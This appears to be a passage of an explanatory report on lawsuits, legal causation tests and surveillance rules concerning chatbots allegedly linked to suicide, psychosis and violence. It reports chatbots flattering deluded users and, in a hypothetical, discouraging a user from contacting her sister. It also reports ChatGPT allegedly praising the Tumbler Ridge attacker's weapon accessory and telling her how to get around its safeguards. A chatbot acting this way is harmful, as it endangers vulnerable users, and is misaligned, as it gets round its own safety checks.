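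Neither the lawyers' statement nor The San Francisco Focal mentions whether ChatGPT also referred him to help. The early reports about Adam Raine left out the 100 referrals too, so this omission means little until OpenAI responds in detail.

The lawyers say the wider litigation is about GPT-4o, but Mathias was probably using a newer model, because his conversations took place in early 2026, months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. If the allegations are accurate, the improvement researchers measured in simulated conversations did not protect him.

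Two other suits filed that week allege psychosis. Like the UCSF patient, one plaintiff, Mariah Hill, had wanted to communicate with someone who had died. Their lawyers say both plaintiffs are recovering.

### Thirty-three suits before one judge

The number of suits has grown quickly. Fortune (2025) reported seven filed on one day in November 2025, four of them over suicides. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted a request to coordinate 12 cases, including those of the Raines and the Adams estate. By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law brought many of them, so the growth reflects how fast lawyers find clients as well as how many people are harmed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also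 sued OpenAI in October, on the same day as the Habib family.

Under coordination, one judge, now Ethan Schulman, manages the cases together, while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. Lawyers can obtain OpenAI's internal documents and question its employees once instead of 33 times. Those documents could show what the company knew about GPT-4o and which safeguards it considered, but every family will still need evidence of what happened to its own relative.

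Coordination also delayed the cases. The February order paused all 12 until a judge took charge, and until then nobody could file motions to force the release of evidence. OpenAI had supported coordination, while the Raines and the Adams estate had opposed it.

The plaintiffs who wanted the cases coordinated wrote in their request that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", which no study has yet established. Part of OpenAI's defence across these cases is that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would put it outside the stricter law on defective products. If the court agrees, claims under that law could fail without anybody deciding whether ChatGPT harmed the people concerned.

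### A judge orders a chat log released

The first big release of evidence will probably come from other lawsuits, over killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in February 2026. Families filed seven federal suits in April, alleging that OpenAI should have reported her to the authorities after flagging her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). The company says it banned the account in June 2025 and that she opened another. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

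OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT secret. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December, as CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. American courts presume that filed documents are public, so the company had to give specific and compelling reasons for sealing them. OpenAI pointed to the Canadian police investigation and to privacy law in British Columbia. But the police had not asked for secrecy, the province opposed it, and nobody there had claimed a privacy interest in the month or more since the request. OpenAI also failed to show that a federal law against disclosing users' electronic communications applies to ChatGPT.

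The judge allowed narrow redactions, mainly of advice about weapons and explosives. She rejected the plaintiffs' request to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, because a central issue is how ChatGPT answered someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. She set the release for 8 December.

Until now, the public has learned about these conversations largely from Mother Jones, which relied on unnamed sources. Its reports describe ChatGPT praising a weapon accessory the attacker had made and telling her how to get around its safeguards. Even if those reports are accurate, they may leave out refusals, warnings or long stretches about something else. Readers will be able to check this in the log. They can also look for signs that she had a plan before ChatGPT contributed to it, though they still won't know whether she would have carried out the attack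 without the chatbot.

The order does not bind the state judge handling the Raine and Habib cases. Other families may also want privacy that these plaintiffs did not, and a suicidal teenager's messages could upset or endanger other vulnerable readers. Giving sealed copies to independent clinicians would serve research better than publishing the messages in full or keeping them completely secret.

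### What a settlement leaves out

Garcia's case was further along than any other when it ended. In January 2026, she and families in several other states told courts they had agreed in principle to settle with Character.AI and Google. A federal judge in Florida dismissed her suit with prejudice in October, so she cannot bring the same claims again.

A trial would have required psychiatrists for both sides to testify about why Setzer died and face cross-examination. The jury might have seen the whole chat log, including which replies he had edited, and the company's internal discussions of safety. A settlement produces no findings on any of this. Garcia may well have had good reasons to settle, since a trial would have meant a public argument about her son's mental state and a chance of losing.

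A settlement is also weak evidence of whether the claim was true. Suppose a company thinks it has a 20% chance of losing $50 million at trial and would spend $3 million on lawyers. Its expected cost is 0.2 × $50 million + $3 million = $13 million, so it would save money by settling for $8 million even if it believed its chatbot was harmless. If companies also settle the cases with the most damaging chat logs and fight the rest, the verdicts will come from an unrepresentative group of cases.

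#### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and an opening offer of $20 million from Disney for its assets. In court papers quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blames high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The bankruptcy does not show that its characters harmed anyone, since a company can run out of money defending claims that would have failed. The papers also list more than 200 parties to notify, but these include creditors of every kind, so the figure is not a count of injured users.

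A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company. Families with unresolved claims have to seek payment alongside its other creditors, and $20 million would cover less than 40% of the debt. This leaves them with less to gain from paying experts to establish what happened.

The sale will also affect who controls the conversations. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that state attorneys general have asked the bankruptcy judge to settle questions of privacy and the protection of minors before the company sells its data. Children wrote many of those messages in confidence, and a buyer should not be free to exploit them. But deleting all the chats would destroy the best record of what the characters told Setzer and other users who died. The judge could forbid commercial use of the chats and require an independent party to preserve any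 relevant to a death or injury.

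## How courts and coroners decide what caused a harm

Jurors have to decide on the evidence in front of them and cannot wait for a large cohort study. Legal tests set which causes count and how sure jurors must be.

To see how the tests work, suppose that Ruth never reached hospital. By July she was telling the chatbot every night that the banks were about to collapse and that she could not face it. One night she wrote that she might phone her sister. The chatbot replied that her sister would never understand, and praised Ruth for seeing clearly. She died by suicide that night. Her mother sues the company in California, alleging that it designed the chatbot badly and failed to warn users.

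### But-for cause, substantial factor and proximate cause

Something is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In a lawsuit, the court compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had behaved properly, so Ruth's mother doesn't have to prove that her daughter would have lived in a world without chatbots. For the design claim, she has to show that Ruth would probably have lived if the chatbot had urged her to make that phone call. For the warning claim, she has to show that Ruth would have read a warning and acted on it, which is harder to believe because Ruth already trusted the chatbot more than her family.

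A harm can have more than one but-for cause, so Ruth's grief could be another.

The but-for test gives an odd result when either of two causes would have been enough alone. Suppose members of a web forum told Ruth the same things as the chatbot that night, and either the forum or the chatbot would have been enough. Neither was necessary, so under a strict but-for test neither caused her death. California avoids this by having juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The state's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that was more than remote or trivial. Except in cases like the forum example, conduct does not qualify if the same harm would have happened without it, so the but-for test still usually matters.

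Proximate cause limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct risky. If the chatbot had kept Ruth typing until she missed her bus, and the next one crashed, the chatbot would be a but-for cause of her injuries. But the company would not be liable, because a bus crash is not a foreseeable result of flattering a deluded user. Suicide is much easier to foresee. A company that counts users showing signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI does, would have difficulty claiming that it did not expect a user like Ruth.

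### When a suicide breaks the chain

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that broke the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. Under that rule, Ruth's mother would lose even if the death would not have happened without the chatbot's reply.

A California appeal court described two exceptions in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). Someone who meant to cause serious distress can be liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, and someone who was only negligent can be liable if the negligence produced a mental condition that left the victim unable to control the impulse to die. Nobody suggests that the company wanted to distress Ruth, so her mother would need the negligence exception. She would probably have to prove that the chatbot caused or worsened her daughter's psychosis, which is the hardest medical question in the case.

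Another exception covers hospitals, jails and others with a duty to keep a person safe. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to extend that duty to pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man. A chatbot company would argue that it resembles a psychiatric hospital even less than a pastor does. Ruth's mother could answer that she is suing over replies that made matters worse, not over a failure to rescue her daughter. Some courts now put less weight on the old rule and focus on whether the suicide was foreseeable, which would help her.

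### How sure a jury has to be

| Proceeding | What somebody has to establish about cause | How sure | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil suit in California | The company's wrongful conduct was a substantial factor in the harm | More likely than not | Damages |
| Manslaughter trial | The defendant's reckless conduct caused the death | Beyond reasonable doubt | Conviction |
| Inquest in England and Wales | The conduct or content made more than a minimal contribution to the death | More likely than not | A public finding, with no ruling on liability |

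An inquest is a coroner's investigation into who died, and when, where and how. Coroners once needed proof to the criminal standard to record a suicide, but the UK Supreme Court lowered this to the civil standard in *Maughan* (2020).

"More likely than not" means any probability above 50%. In the invented figures used earlier to compare chatbots, 12 in every 1,000 users of a sycophantic chatbot fell ill, and only 7 would have fallen ill with a better-behaved one. From those figures alone, the chance that the sycophantic design made the difference for any one of the 12 is 5/12, or 42%. More generally:

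probability of causation = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk

The estimated probability that a chatbot caused a user's harm exceeds 50% when the relative risk is above 2. The true probability can be higher if the chatbot also prevents some cases or makes others happen sooner.

Evidence about Ruth herself can change the answer. Suppose that in her chat log the chatbot is the first to mention a code, and that this is twice as likely in someone the chatbot made ill as in someone who would have fallen ill anyway. The odds that the chatbot caused her illness, as her mother claims, then rise from 5:7 to 10:7, a probability of 59%. A juror who accepted those figures should find that the chatbot caused Ruth's illness, despite a 41% chance of being wrong.

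Scientists usually want stronger evidence than civil courts do before they call an effect established. Suppose a study finds that validating replies multiply the risk of psychosis by 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 7. Most researchers would call the link unproven because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. But the best single estimate gives a probability of causation of 60%, which could be enough for a civil verdict. Conversely, a huge study that precisely estimated the relative risk at 1.3 would settle general causation, but the probability that the replies caused any one patient's psychosis would be only 23%.

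Courts and researchers use different thresholds for causation because a researcher can wait for more data, whereas if a court declines to decide, the company in practice wins.

### Getting an expert past the judge

When the medical link is disputed, American courts generally expect expert evidence on both general and specific causation. A judge screens this testimony before the jury hears it. If the judge excludes a plaintiff's only causation expert, the plaintiff usually loses without a trial.

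Federal judges follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects, when deciding whether to admit expert testimony. They consider whether the expert's method is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it, and how often it goes wrong. When the case returned to a lower court, the judges required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk, because only then would it more likely than not have caused a particular exposed child's birth defects. These rules would govern the federal suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate.

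In the coordinated cases in San Francisco, *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) governs expert testimony. The judge must exclude an expert's opinion if it is speculative or if the material the expert relies on does not support it, but may not exclude it merely for being unpersuasive.

An expert for Ruth's mother would list the possible causes of her illness, including bereavement, sleep loss, a first episode of an inherited disorder and the chatbot, and then try to rule out every cause except the chatbot. The expert cannot list the chatbot without some evidence that chatbots can cause psychosis. *ChatGPT will see you now*, in *Advocate Magazine*, says that "studies confirm addiction and worsening depression". A defence lawyer could challenge an expert who repeated that, because the randomised trials did not find that chatbots worsened the average user's mental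 health, and nobody has measured whether users develop psychosis more often than similar non-users.

Narrower opinions are much easier to defend. An expert could cite the experiments by Cheng and colleagues as evidence that a flattering chatbot makes people surer they are right, and tests with simulated users as evidence that safer replies were technically possible. The log would show what the chatbot added to Ruth's beliefs and how she responded. Earlier medical notes and phone records could show whether she was ill or sleepless before the heavy use began. A psychiatrist could reasonably conclude from this evidence that the chatbot strengthened and shaped the delusion. Claiming that chatbots cause psychosis would be an unnecessary risk, and Ruth's mother may not need that claim if the narrower opinion explains why her daughter didn't phone her sister.

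In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a case about what a drug company had to tell its investors, the US Supreme Court observed that judges often admit testimony about causation without statistically significant data. A judge would still have to decide whether case reports and short experiments are enough evidence in a case about a disputed psychiatric injury.

### Words as a cause of death

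Michelle Carter was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, 18, died by suicide in Massachusetts in 2014. She had urged him towards it in text messages for days. At her trial for involuntary manslaughter, the judge found those messages reckless but was not satisfied that they had caused the death. He convicted her because, when Roy stopped partway through the attempt, she told him by phone to go back to it.

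The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. Roy's hesitation made it unusually clear what would have happened without Carter's influence, because at that moment he had already chosen to live. The evidence of what she said to him was weaker, since nobody had recorded the call and the main evidence was a message Carter later sent to a friend. A chat log would preserve such an exchange. In Ruth's log, a lawyer would look first at the moment when she thought of phoning her sister.

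The case is a limited guide to chatbots because Carter knew Roy, understood his fears and had the state of mind that manslaughter requires. A chatbot cannot be a defendant, so prosecutors would have to prove recklessness by the company or its staff.

#### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In her last six months she had saved, liked or shared 16,300 Instagram posts, of which 2,100 were about depression, self-harm or suicide. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He said the material had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way.

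At the inquest into Molly Russell's death, the coroner, Andrew Walker, named both her depression and the online content she had seen as contributing to her death, and did not have to say which mattered more. He also did not have to find that she would have lived without Instagram, so his conclusion is weaker than a finding of but-for cause. English law bars coroners from wording a conclusion so that it appears to decide civil liability or a named person's criminal liability. The inquest is still the closest precedent for how a coroner could treat a chatbot's replies to a young person who was already depressed. A chatbot case might be clearer in one respect, because the chatbot writes its replies for one user.

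#### A Los Angeles jury and social media

In March 2026 a California jury decided the first trial in a large group of lawsuits over social media and young people's mental health. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as K.G.M., said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health struggles, as Fortune (2026) reports. Meta, which owns Instagram, attributed her difficulties to other causes, including her home life.

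Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) shows how the judge put causation to the jury. After finding that Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, the jurors had to say whether that negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." They answered yes, and gave the same answer to a separate question about Meta's failure to warn. The form had no question about whether Instagram was the main cause, or how ill K.G.M. would have been without it. The court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) records that the jurors also found YouTube's negligence a substantial factor.

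The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. Ten of the 12 jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question, Good Morning America reports, and California requires only nine in a civil case. The jury awarded her $3 million, with Meta to pay 70% and YouTube 30%, and another $3 million in punitive damages, according to MLex.

Percentages like these divide responsibility between defendants. They do not mean that Instagram caused 70% of K.G.M.'s distress, which nobody knows how to measure. The verdict shows that a jury can find a product harmful to one troubled young person while researchers still disagree about its effects on young people in general. It is a weaker guide to cases in which the user has died, because K.G.M. could tell the jury what the apps had done to her.

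### The Garcia ruling

The most important ruling on a chatbot so far came in Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled on requests to dismiss the case, so she took Garcia's factual allegations as true and did not decide why Setzer died. She let the wrongful death, negligence and product liability claims go ahead, as reported in MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). She dismissed the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet. She also dismissed a claim of intentionally inflicting emotional distress, because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough.

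Product liability was the harder issue because American courts have been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. The court feared that such liability "could seriously inhibit those who wish to share thoughts and theories" (quoted by the Free Speech Center).

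Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. On this approach, a missing age check would be a design defect, while a character's opinion about love or death would be an idea. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She accepted this but-for claim for the sake of argument, but at trial Garcia would have had to prove that a better-designed app would have saved her son.

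The line is hard to draw for sycophancy. When the chatbot tells Ruth that the repeated digits are a code, it expresses an idea, but it may do so because the company trained it on ratings that rewarded agreement. Plaintiffs will describe how the company trained the chatbot, while defendants will describe what it said.

Because the case settled in January 2026, no appeal court has reviewed Conway's approach, as *The Listener's First Amendment* notes. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the approach as an extension of rulings on social media, but courts disagree about those rulings too. The California judge managing the state's social media cases had ruled that the platforms were not products, and K.G.M. won on negligence instead. If the San Francisco court takes the same view of ChatGPT, the families could argue negligence, but they would still need to prove that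 ChatGPT caused the harm.

The reported rulings in the OpenAI cases have been procedural, covering matters such as coordination, overlapping suits and the secrecy of chat logs. The plaintiffs described eight cases when they asked for coordination, and in four of them they argue "negligence per se", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Under that doctrine, breaking a safety law can count as carelessness, but the plaintiff must still show that the breach caused the harm.

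### What each side can argue

The long-standing rule that a defendant takes the victim as found gives Ruth's mother a good answer to the objection that her daughter was fragile. If a careless driver bumps a man whose skull is unusually thin, the driver is liable for the whole injury, even if most people would only have been bruised. Ruth's grief and any inherited risk of psychosis would therefore not excuse the company. If she had described them to the chatbot, that would make the harm easier to foresee.

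But the rule applies only after the plaintiff has proved that the defendant's wrong caused some injury. It does not make a company pay for an illness that would have run the same course anyway. The four explanations of Ruth's illness therefore have different legal consequences:

| Explanation | Consequence for her mother's claim |
|---|---|
| The chatbot started the illness | Strongest claim; her vulnerability is no defence |
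| It worsened or hastened an illness already coming | It can still be a cause of death; her poorer outlook may reduce the damages |
| It shaped only the content | It is a cause if that content led to her death, for example by making her fear a collapse or distrust her sister |
| She used it heavily because she was already ill | The claim fails, unless particular replies changed what she did |

In the last two rows, families with a vulnerable relative may do better than the medical evidence suggests. A company could prove that Ruth was psychotic before she opened the app and still lose the case because of the app's final reply.

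The defence can make a serious case from the same history. OpenAI argues that Adam Raine's full chats show his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company cites his earlier suicidal thoughts and the times ChatGPT referred him to help. A jury may doubt that one more safe reply would have saved someone who had been in danger for years and had ignored good advice many times. Plaintiffs can respond that he had survived those years until the disputed conversations.

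OpenAI also argues that Raine's misuse of ChatGPT, in breach of its terms, caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). This seems a weaker argument about cause. In California, misuse generally defeats a product claim only if the company could not have foreseen it, although a jury may reduce the damages for a user's own fault. Teenagers often ignore terms of service, and a person in a suicidal crisis is unlikely to consult them.

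Some objections to liability apply even if the chatbot's words contributed to the harm. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment bars liability for speech "allegedly resulting in suicide" (George Mason University, 2026), and compared the suit with failed ones over music, films and games. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the law professor Eugene Volokh notes that *Romeo and Juliet* romanticizes teenage suicide and says juries should not judge whether that was reasonable. The concern about literature is fair, but the comparison is imperfect because a play, unlike a chatbot, doesn't respond to what a person tells it.

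### States that sue without proving a death

State attorneys general can avoid much of this argument by suing over how a company treated consumers as a whole. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* calls the complaint a template for other states. On 1 June, Florida filed the first state suit against OpenAI. The suit also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

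Four of the ten claims in the Florida Attorney General's complaint (2026) rely on the state's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices. An act is deceptive under that law if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. Florida alleges, for instance, that OpenAI assured the public ChatGPT was safe while knowing it often gave dangerous information. The state could try to prove this from advertisements and internal test results, without showing why any particular person died. The maximum penalty is $10,000 for each wilful violation, so if a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 misled Floridians, OpenAI could owe $1 billion.

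Even those four claims involve some question of causation. To show that a practice was unfair, Florida pleads that it substantially injured consumers, who could not reasonably have avoided the injury. That requires evidence of harm to residents as a group, which is closer to general than to specific causation. Five of the other claims, for negligence, defective products and fraud, seek damages for harm that OpenAI allegedly caused. In the negligence claims, Florida alleges that the company's conduct was a "proximate cause" and a "substantial factor", as a family would in its own lawsuit. The tenth claim, for public nuisance, also alleges harm to public health.

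ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Florida's complaint also uses Adam Raine's death to illustrate the danger to minors. The death may influence a jury even if the state never has to prove what caused it. On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), which could restrict OpenAI's conduct before any trial.

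On 14 October eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that the suits rely on consumer-protection law. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people towards suicide or violence. OpenAI answered that it has built protections for children, that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day. These figures are reassuring about most teenagers but are little evidence about the few who talk to ChatGPT for hours.

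Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that state law lets her act for "the whole group of Iowans who have been hurt" (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Her Nebraska counterpart wants a local jury to decide "what the Nebraska harm was". These remarks suggest that the states intend to present evidence of injury as well as misleading statements. The Iowa Attorney General acknowledged in a memo on hiring outside lawyers that the case would involve claims that "have not been litigated to judgment in any court".

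Social media offers a precedent for this approach too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) describes two jury decisions in two days. One awarded $6 million to K.G.M., who had to prove that the apps harmed her. In the other, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. New Mexico allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the total represents at least 75,000 violations. The state did not have to prove what caused any one child's illness.

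## How cases are recorded and how a surveillance system could work

Lawsuits bring out detailed evidence, but only about a few people. A doctor who suspects that a drug made a patient psychotic can tell a national agency, which compares her report with others about the same drug, but she usually has nowhere comparable to report a suspected chatbot case. Some cases reach databases, regulators and health statistics, but these serve other purposes and lack much of the information an investigator would need.

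### Databases built from news stories

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news stories about AI and uses AI to classify them. It labels an event an "incident" if an AI system led to harm and a "hazard" if it could have but didn't. *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, the monitor's entry on the Danish study of psychiatric notes, includes an AI-written explanation that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides."

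The researchers claimed much less, and Østergaard accepts that they did not show causation. The monitor's categories may have contributed to the mistake, because classifying the study as an incident meant recording that AI had led to harm. A third category, "complementary information", would have suited a study better. The page has a notice that its contents should not be reported as the OECD's official view, but anyone who only counts incidents will include this one.

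People submit articles to the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, and editors group those about the same event so that one heavily reported lawsuit isn't counted a dozen times. But both databases depend mainly on journalists, so they miss patients whose stories never reach the news.

### Complaints, device reports and health records

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accepts complaints from anyone who thinks a company has treated them badly. Several similar complaints about one chatbot could alert the agency to a problem. But the FTC does not verify each complaint, and its form, which is mainly used to report fraud, is poorly suited to collecting a psychiatric history.

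The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a reporting system for medical devices that is closer to what is needed. Manufacturers must report when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, so they cannot wait for proof. But the rule covers only products intended for medical purposes, which excludes general-purpose chatbots. An app that claims to treat depression could therefore be covered even if it has only a few thousand users, while ChatGPT is not, however many people ask it about their depression.

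Hospitals also summarize each admission with diagnosis codes, for billing and statistics. Ruth's codes would show a psychotic illness but not her chatbot use. Because diagnosis codes don't record chatbot use, the Danish and Vanderbilt researchers had to search the text of patients' notes. A new code for it would help only if staff asked patients about their chatbot use.

Emergency departments can detect a change faster. The CDC's *Emergency Department Surveillance of Nonfatal Suicide-Related Outcomes* describes a programme in ten states that tracks suicidal thoughts and attempts almost as they happen, using symptoms recorded before doctors confirm a diagnosis. When a children's hospital in Rhode Island suspected that more young people were arriving in crisis, state officials quickly found a rise in one type of attempt among girls under 18 and started a prevention campaign. They found the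 rise because staff had recorded what the attempts had in common, but staff do not routinely record what patients discussed with a chatbot.

The national register of violent deaths draws on death certificates and on reports from police and medical examiners. It is more detailed but takes longer. In May 2021, its data showed that 14 people who died by suicide in Oregon in 2020 shared a feature the state had recorded only once before. Officials then reread the medical examiners' accounts, began monitoring for new cases and wrote a fact sheet for examiners on what to look for.

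Oregon found its cluster months late, even though the examiners had recorded the shared feature. If 14 people had died after similar exchanges with one chatbot, the register would not show the pattern unless someone had checked their phones and recorded the exchanges.

### What the law makes companies count

| Rule | What companies must report or keep | Start | Does it count harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
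| California SB 243 | Yearly number of crisis referrals, and safety protocols | Reports from 1 July 2027 | No |
| Oregon SB 1546 and Washington HB 2225 | Yearly number of crisis referrals, and safety protocols | 1 January 2027 | No |
| California SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Risk assessments, audits and some conversation records | Main duties from 1 July 2027 | No public count |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | August 2025 | Yes, if the model led to it, even indirectly |
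| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes, if a causal link is at least reasonably likely |
| China's rules on human-like services | Bans on encouraging self-harm and inducing dependency | 15 July 2026 | Not through these bans |

#### American states

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Each year, companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The first reports will cover 2026. The office will publish the figures, which must not identify anyone.

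The number of times a chatbot refers users to help does not measure harm, and a high number can be a good sign. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 conversations in which users express suicidal thoughts. The first refers the user to help in 9,000 of them and the second in 3,000. The second chatbot's company will report a third as many referrals, and a careless reader will think its product is safer. A report of referral counts would include every time ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help but would omit his death.

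An earlier draft would have produced more information. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, companies would have had to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought up the subject, and to undergo regular independent audits. The second count would have needed careful interpretation, because asking a despairing person about suicidal thoughts is often appropriate. But auditors could have reviewed a sample of the conversations to separate sensible questions from dangerous suggestions.

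*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) shows that Oregon and Washington have also chosen to count referrals. According to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, nearly a dozen states now require companies to detect suicidal expressions, and most of those laws include some public reporting. Hanson warns that the figures will be unreliable because chatbots often miss vague or passive suicidal thoughts. In one test, a chatbot treated a user's remark about wondering about death as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources, so the referral count would leave out a user like this.

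Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California's second law is named after Adam Raine and had OpenAI's support. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies that allow children to use their chatbots to assess the risks before releasing one and to let outsiders report incidents to the company.

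Under the June version of the bill, the state attorney general would have run a public reporting system and given qualified researchers anonymised data from the audits (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). The official summary of the final law mentions neither.

The part of Adam's Law most useful to investigators may be its rule on evidence. If a company knows that a child user has died or seriously harmed themselves, it must keep any conversations that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. But the wording leaves unclear whether the company's knowledge or the harm itself must be "based on" the child's conversations. If it is the harm, a company could argue that it need not keep the conversations until somebody has shown that they led to the harm, which may be impossible to show without them.

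#### The European Union and China

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health or certain other damage. It does not require the office to publish the reports.

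A separate duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists incident reporting among the obligations for these systems. The law firm Cooley says the EU adopted the final text of the amendment on 29 June 2026. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. A chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because vulnerable people use it, so many of the products in this literature may never come under these rules.

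Under the high-risk rules, a company must report an incident once it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. That threshold could let a company delay reporting delusions until it has evidence that nobody has yet produced, though it may work for factory machine injuries. The FDA's threshold for devices, that the product *may* have contributed, would bring in more coincidental cases but also more of the evidence needed to identify them as coincidences.

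The amendment also means that the AI Office would receive many of the reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office will supervise systems, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also built the underlying model, and will receive serious-incident reports about them.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that they forbid content that encourages self-harm or suicide, or that induces emotional dependency capable of distorting real relationships. The rules cover dependency at any age, which Just Security contrasts with American laws that focus on children and suicide. The bans do not provide a count of the people these services harm.

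Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes draft Chinese rules from December 2025 that would require companies to bring in a human operator and contact a guardian or emergency contact in cases of suicide or self-harm. Records of these interventions would help investigators find serious cases, though a chatbot may detect a crisis it did not cause.

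### Defining a case before judging its cause

Several researchers have proposed adapting reporting methods from drug safety. Hudon and Stip, in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, call for standard incident reports modelled on those for medicines. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes that term for unintended negative outcomes "temporally associated" with using a digital system. The definition does not require proof that the system caused the outcome, and it includes dependence and social withdrawal as well as psychosis.

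That breadth helps researchers notice unexpected harms, but counting cases requires a stricter rule. For delusions, a case might be a new or clearly worse delusion in someone who had used a chatbot in the previous 30 days. Including any recent use is better than setting a minimum, such as an hour a day for a month, because a minimum would probably exclude the UCSF patient, Ms. A, whose first delusions followed two nights without sleep. Recording the amount of use separately would let researchers test later whether heavier users fare worse.

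The reports also need to grade certainty. Vaccine-safety researchers grade how sure they are that an event happened before asking whether the vaccine caused it. The same approach could work for chatbots, with separate grades for how certain the harm and the chatbot use are.

| Grade | Evidence of the illness or injury | Evidence of the chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| A | A clinician examined the person, or an official investigated the death | A complete, dated log |
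| B | Records from the time, without an examination | Part of a log, or dated screenshots |
| C | Somebody's later account | Somebody's later account |

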